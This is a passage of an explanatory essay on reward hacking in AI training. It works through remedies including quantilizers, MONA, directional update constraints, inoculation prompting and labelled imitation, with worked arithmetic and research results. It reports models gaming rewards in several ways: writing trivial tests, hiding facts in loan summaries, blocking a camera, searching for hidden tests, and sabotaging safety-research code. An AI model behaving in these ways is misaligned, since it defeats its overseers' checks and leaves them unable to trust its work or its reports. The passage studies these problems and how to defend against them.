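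None of this is an objection to using rewards in training. In Turner's view, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so it doesn't have to describe the goal we want the model to learn. A model could learn to work honestly from a flawed reward if it never came across the flaws. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every fixed reward can be gamed, but this matters less on Turner's view because the trained model may not be trying to maximise the reward at all.

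### Whether anything has to withstand an adversary

One long online exchange about this argument used the example of an AI system trained to make diamonds. The system's learned idea of a diamond also covers a kind of fake that is far cheaper to make in bulk. One side expected the system to discover the fake, because a good planner finds whatever scores highest. The other side replied that training had given the system no reason to look for it. The system had learned to do things that lead to diamonds, such as studying geology and visiting jewellers, and making the fake would take quite different steps.

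Whether a planner exploits flaws in the standard used to score its plans depends partly on where the candidate plans come from. If you ask an image generator for 10,000 pictures and keep the five that a face detector rates highest, you will probably get five faces. If you search all possible arrangements of pixels for the highest rating, you will probably get meaningless patterns that happen to set off the detector, even though its flaws are the same in both cases. Both sides of the exchange accepted that a planner that scores every possible future, like the second search, needs a standard that no input can fool.

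The best reply to Turner is that training is a search, whether or not the model is trying to beat anyone. In one simplified training process, each update multiplies the odds of exploiting rather than working honestly by e raised to half the difference in reward. If honest work earns 0.6 on average and the exploit earns 1, the odds grow by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, per update. An exploit that starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 becomes as likely as honest work after about 35 updates, even if the model doesn't know that it is exploiting anything.

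The same calculation supports part of Turner's position, because training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has tried it. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of using the exploit, a run of a million attempts has only a 0.1 percent chance of including it. So the two sides disagree partly about how often a capable model finds exploits by chance.

Recent evidence suggests that language-model agents often do so. Gui's coding models searched for leaked answers whenever honest work stalled, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days studying a scorer, much as the second child studied his mother. These cases make it hard to dismiss score-seeking agents as a theorist's assumption, though they don't prove that every reward-trained system will become one.

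A sensible agent considers only two or three plans instead of all of them, but this also does little to support Turner's case. Critics point out that useful plans are rare, so whatever produced those two or three must already have selected strongly for something. Even if some selection is unavoidable, a designer can still try to limit its strength.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

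Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a precise limit of this kind, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from it at random. With q = 1 it copies the person, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser.

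The safety guarantee takes only a few lines. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and let c(a) be its true cost, which may be zero but not negative. The designer doesn't need to know c. The quantilizer chooses a with probability Q(a), which is γ(a)/q inside the top fraction and 0 outside it, so Q(a) is never more than γ(a)/q. Then

expected cost = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

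The last sum is the expected cost under the trusted distribution. A quantilizer therefore raises expected cost by a factor of at most 1/q, however inaccurately the utility function scores the actions.

Suppose a disaster costs 1, anything else costs 0, and one in 10,000 actions drawn from the trusted distribution causes a disaster, so the expected cost is 0.0001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.0001/0.01 = 0.01, or one disaster in 100 actions. That worst case occurs when every disastrous action ranks in the top 1 percent. A maximiser using the same flawed ranking might choose a disaster every time. At q = 0.0001, the bound rises to 1, so it no longer limits how often the quantilizer causes disasters.

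Drawing 100 actions from the trusted distribution and keeping the best gives the same limit on harm, because no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution. The action it picks is on average at about the 99.0th percentile, while the quantilizer's is at the 99.5th. The quantilizer's advantage is an instance of Taylor's more general result that no other method with the same limit on harm has a higher expected utility.

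The limit applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. With q = 0.01, an idea that people would have once in a million tries comes up at most once in 10,000. Quantilizers also do badly over repeated choices. Suppose a harm requires two unusual steps, each with a 1 percent chance under the trusted distribution, so that the pair occurs once in 10,000 tries. If each step is the top 1 percent of its own ranking, a system that quantilizes every step separately takes both with certainty. Quantilizing over whole plans would keep the chance to at most 1 in 100, but someone has to supply a trusted distribution over whole plans.

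Critics often object that a system that settles for "good enough" might build a maximiser to do the work, since that would surely be good enough. MIRI answers in its summary that a quantilizer will seldom do this if the trusted distribution seldom does. The answer is fair, but it shows how much the method depends on that distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. It also raises the question of how a designer would estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. To measure a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000, a designer would need a great many observations of trusted behaviour and people who can recognise the disasters.

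*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) assumes a limit on how many states of the environment report a false reward, instead of relying on trusted behaviour. For example, an agent might be able to settle in any of 10,000 states whose reported rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, where 100 of the reports are false and the true reward is 0. An agent that maximises reported reward may settle in one of those 100 states and get a true reward of 0. An agent that picks at random among states reporting at least 0.9 has about 1,000 to choose from. Even if these include all 100 false ones, about 90% of them report truthfully, so the agent's average true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The guarantee can be much weaker if the agent has to spend time travelling between good states, as it would in most realistic tasks.

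It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a neural network. The obvious way is to rank demonstrations by the proxy reward and train a model to imitate the top fraction q, but with q = 0.01 this discards 99 percent of the data, and the bound doesn't cover errors in imitation. One of the people behind a related proposal for risk-averse AI, in a comment on the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, calls training a quantilizer an open problem. In practice, developers use a cruder but related method, penalising a language model for drifting from its starting point.

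### Removing the reward for long plans

Many damaging exploits take several steps, with an early step that pays off only later. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method for removing that payoff, called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it, whereas MONA gives credit only for the action's immediate reward and for an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action looks for the future.

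In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward when the program passed the tests. To illustrate the incentives with invented numbers, suppose a program passes thorough tests 60 percent of the time and trivial tests every time, and the overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and trivial tests 0.2.

| Tests written in the first step | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
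|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because it credits the first step with the later reward. MONA removes that credit, so the choice of tests depends only on how the overseer rates them. The overseer doesn't have to notice that an exploit is under way, as long as it doesn't prefer the step that sets one up.

The DeepMind team found the predicted difference in this task and in two others. In one, a model summarised loan applications and then used its summaries to decide on them, and ordinary training taught it to hide a sensitive fact about the applicant in the summary. In the other, a simulated agent was supposed to push only one box into a hole in view of a camera, and ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more. MONA prevented both exploits. The environments were small and built so that the exploit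 needed more than one step, the case MONA should handle best.

MONA rules out good plans whose early steps the overseer doesn't recognise as valuable in advance. For example, ordinary training can discover from the result that a surprising move helps 50 steps later, but MONA can't. Exploits within a single step also remain possible, such as writing tests that look thorough but check nothing. The overseer must also judge the step itself, rather than rely on records of which steps later earned reward. An overseer trained on such records would learn that trivial tests lead to success and start approving them.

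### Restricting the direction of updates

A more recent method limits which changes training can make to the network. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) first compares a clean training run with one in which the model learned to exploit a loophole. A weight matrix changes in many directions during training, but a few of them usually account for most of the change. In the clean run, the main direction at step 20 had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the main direction at step 80, where 1 means identical. In the exploiting run, the average was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers the similarity fell below 0.1.

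This suggested a way to hold training on course. The researchers first train the model briefly on clean, supervised examples and record how each weight matrix changes. They break that change down into directions, ranked by size, and keep the largest K. During reinforcement learning, they replace each update G with

U Λ Uᵀ G,

where the columns of U are the K trusted directions and Λ weights each one by its share of their total size. If there are two trusted directions with sizes 3 and 1, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. An update with components of 2 in each of these directions and 2 in some third direction becomes 1.5, 0.5 and 0.

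The researchers tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, using about 24,000 mathematics problems presented with a loophole that let the model score without solving them. The table shows the true reward, which they measured with the loophole removed.

| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the problems | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
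| Penalty on large gradients | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Preference for flat regions of the loss | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The peaks are close together, so almost all of the benefit comes from avoiding the collapse. How long the benefit lasts is less certain. With ordinary training, the proxy reward reached about 0.9 within 50 steps. With one trusted direction, it did not reach that level in 400 steps, but Deng and colleagues claim only 200 steps without exploitation for the versions with 5 and 10 trusted directions. Judging by their batch sizes, two passes take roughly 190 steps, so the table probably ends about where those two versions begin to fail. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary.

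Using fewer trusted directions suppresses exploits for longer but leaves the model less room to learn. The method also needs clean examples of the task, so someone must be able to tell which examples are clean. And it can work only if exploits require different changes to the network than honest work does. That seems plausible for a loophole in the wording of a mathematics problem, but less so for a coding agent, which may use the same skill to search a disk for the cause of a bug and for the hidden tests.

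### Changing what an exploit teaches

Some methods let the training process find exploits and try to control what the model learns from them. In inoculation prompting, which several groups tested in 2025, developers whose training data contain unwanted behaviour add an instruction that requests or permits it, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour during training, the behaviour is no longer evidence of how the model acts by default.

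In an early experiment with harmless traits, researchers trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an added instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish. When they removed the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still in capitals, so it had learned the trait that the instruction did not mention.

Anthropic tried the method on reward hacking in November 2025, using coding environments it knew models could cheat. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging code meant for safety research. When Anthropic told the models in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, this wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent, although the models still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks.

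Inoculation limits how far the habit of gaming spreads, but the objective remains just as easy to game. Developers also give up the honest practice that those tasks might have provided, and they have to know roughly what kind of exploit to expect, or the instruction won't cover it. Giving agents permission to cheat would be reckless in an environment where they can reach other people's computers.

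The proposal for appeals and paired reports described earlier ends with a more thorough version of the same idea. The developers train a model on rewards, but they use it only to explore and never release it. They collect its attempts, good and bad, and describe the reward each one earned, the method it used and whether it involved an exploit. They then train a fresh model to reproduce each attempt from the task and the description. When they use the new model, they ask it for a successful attempt without exploits.

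Training does not reward the new model for finding a better exploit, because its objective is to match the recorded attempts. More optimisation makes it copy them more accurately. The developers can also ask for less than the highest reward, which gives them something like a quantilizer with an adjustable q. However, the method requires a second round of training and gives the model little incentive to surpass the best attempts in the collection.

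The method then depends on how accurate the descriptions are. Suppose the collection holds 800 honest successes and 200 exploits that earned full reward, and the labeller catches 90 percent of the exploits. The attempts marked as clean successes then include 800 honest ones and 20 exploits. A model that imitated the collection perfectly would exploit 2.4 percent of the time when asked for a clean success, which may be tolerable. On a task that can't be done honestly, however, the only attempts marked as clean successes are exploits the labeller missed, so asking for a clean success means asking for one of those. The collection therefore needs plenty of attempts in which the model reports that it failed, and developers have to be willing to ask for them. The proposal includes no experiments.

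### Combining limits with referees

All these methods need someone to recognise good behaviour at some point, so they can't replace referees completely, but they do change how much optimisation a referee has to withstand. The quantilizer is the clearest example, because its bound still holds if a referee first removes some of the actions.

The trusted distribution in the earlier example leads to disaster once in 10,000 actions. If a referee rejects 95 percent of the disastrous actions and hardly any others, the disaster rate among accepted actions falls to about 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005. Choosing from the top-scoring 1 percent of accepted actions raises the rate to at most 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, even if every disaster the referee missed has a very high score. The referee only has to catch 95 percent of the trusted distribution's own disastrous mistakes, not 95 percent of the exploits an attacker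 might design to get past it. A harsher referee is not always safer, since one that also rejected half of all harmless actions would double the bound to 1 in 1,000. To test the referee on even 100 disasters, the designers would have to examine about a million trusted actions.

Debate might help MONA's overseer, who must judge where a step is leading. A critic could point out, for example, that a proposed set of tests checks almost nothing. The critic could still mislead the overseer about a single step, as Bob misled the judge in DeepMind's debate experiments, but neither player would be rewarded for plans that unfold over many steps.

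Restricted updates and labelled imitation both need data that someone has checked. Auditors could supply some of it, and so could confessions, in which a model reports its own exploits. The exploits an attacker finds could also be added to the data, with correct descriptions, as well as being used to retrain the referee. The instruction added in inoculation matters for exploits that the referee misses, since those it catches earn no reward and so training doesn't reinforce them.
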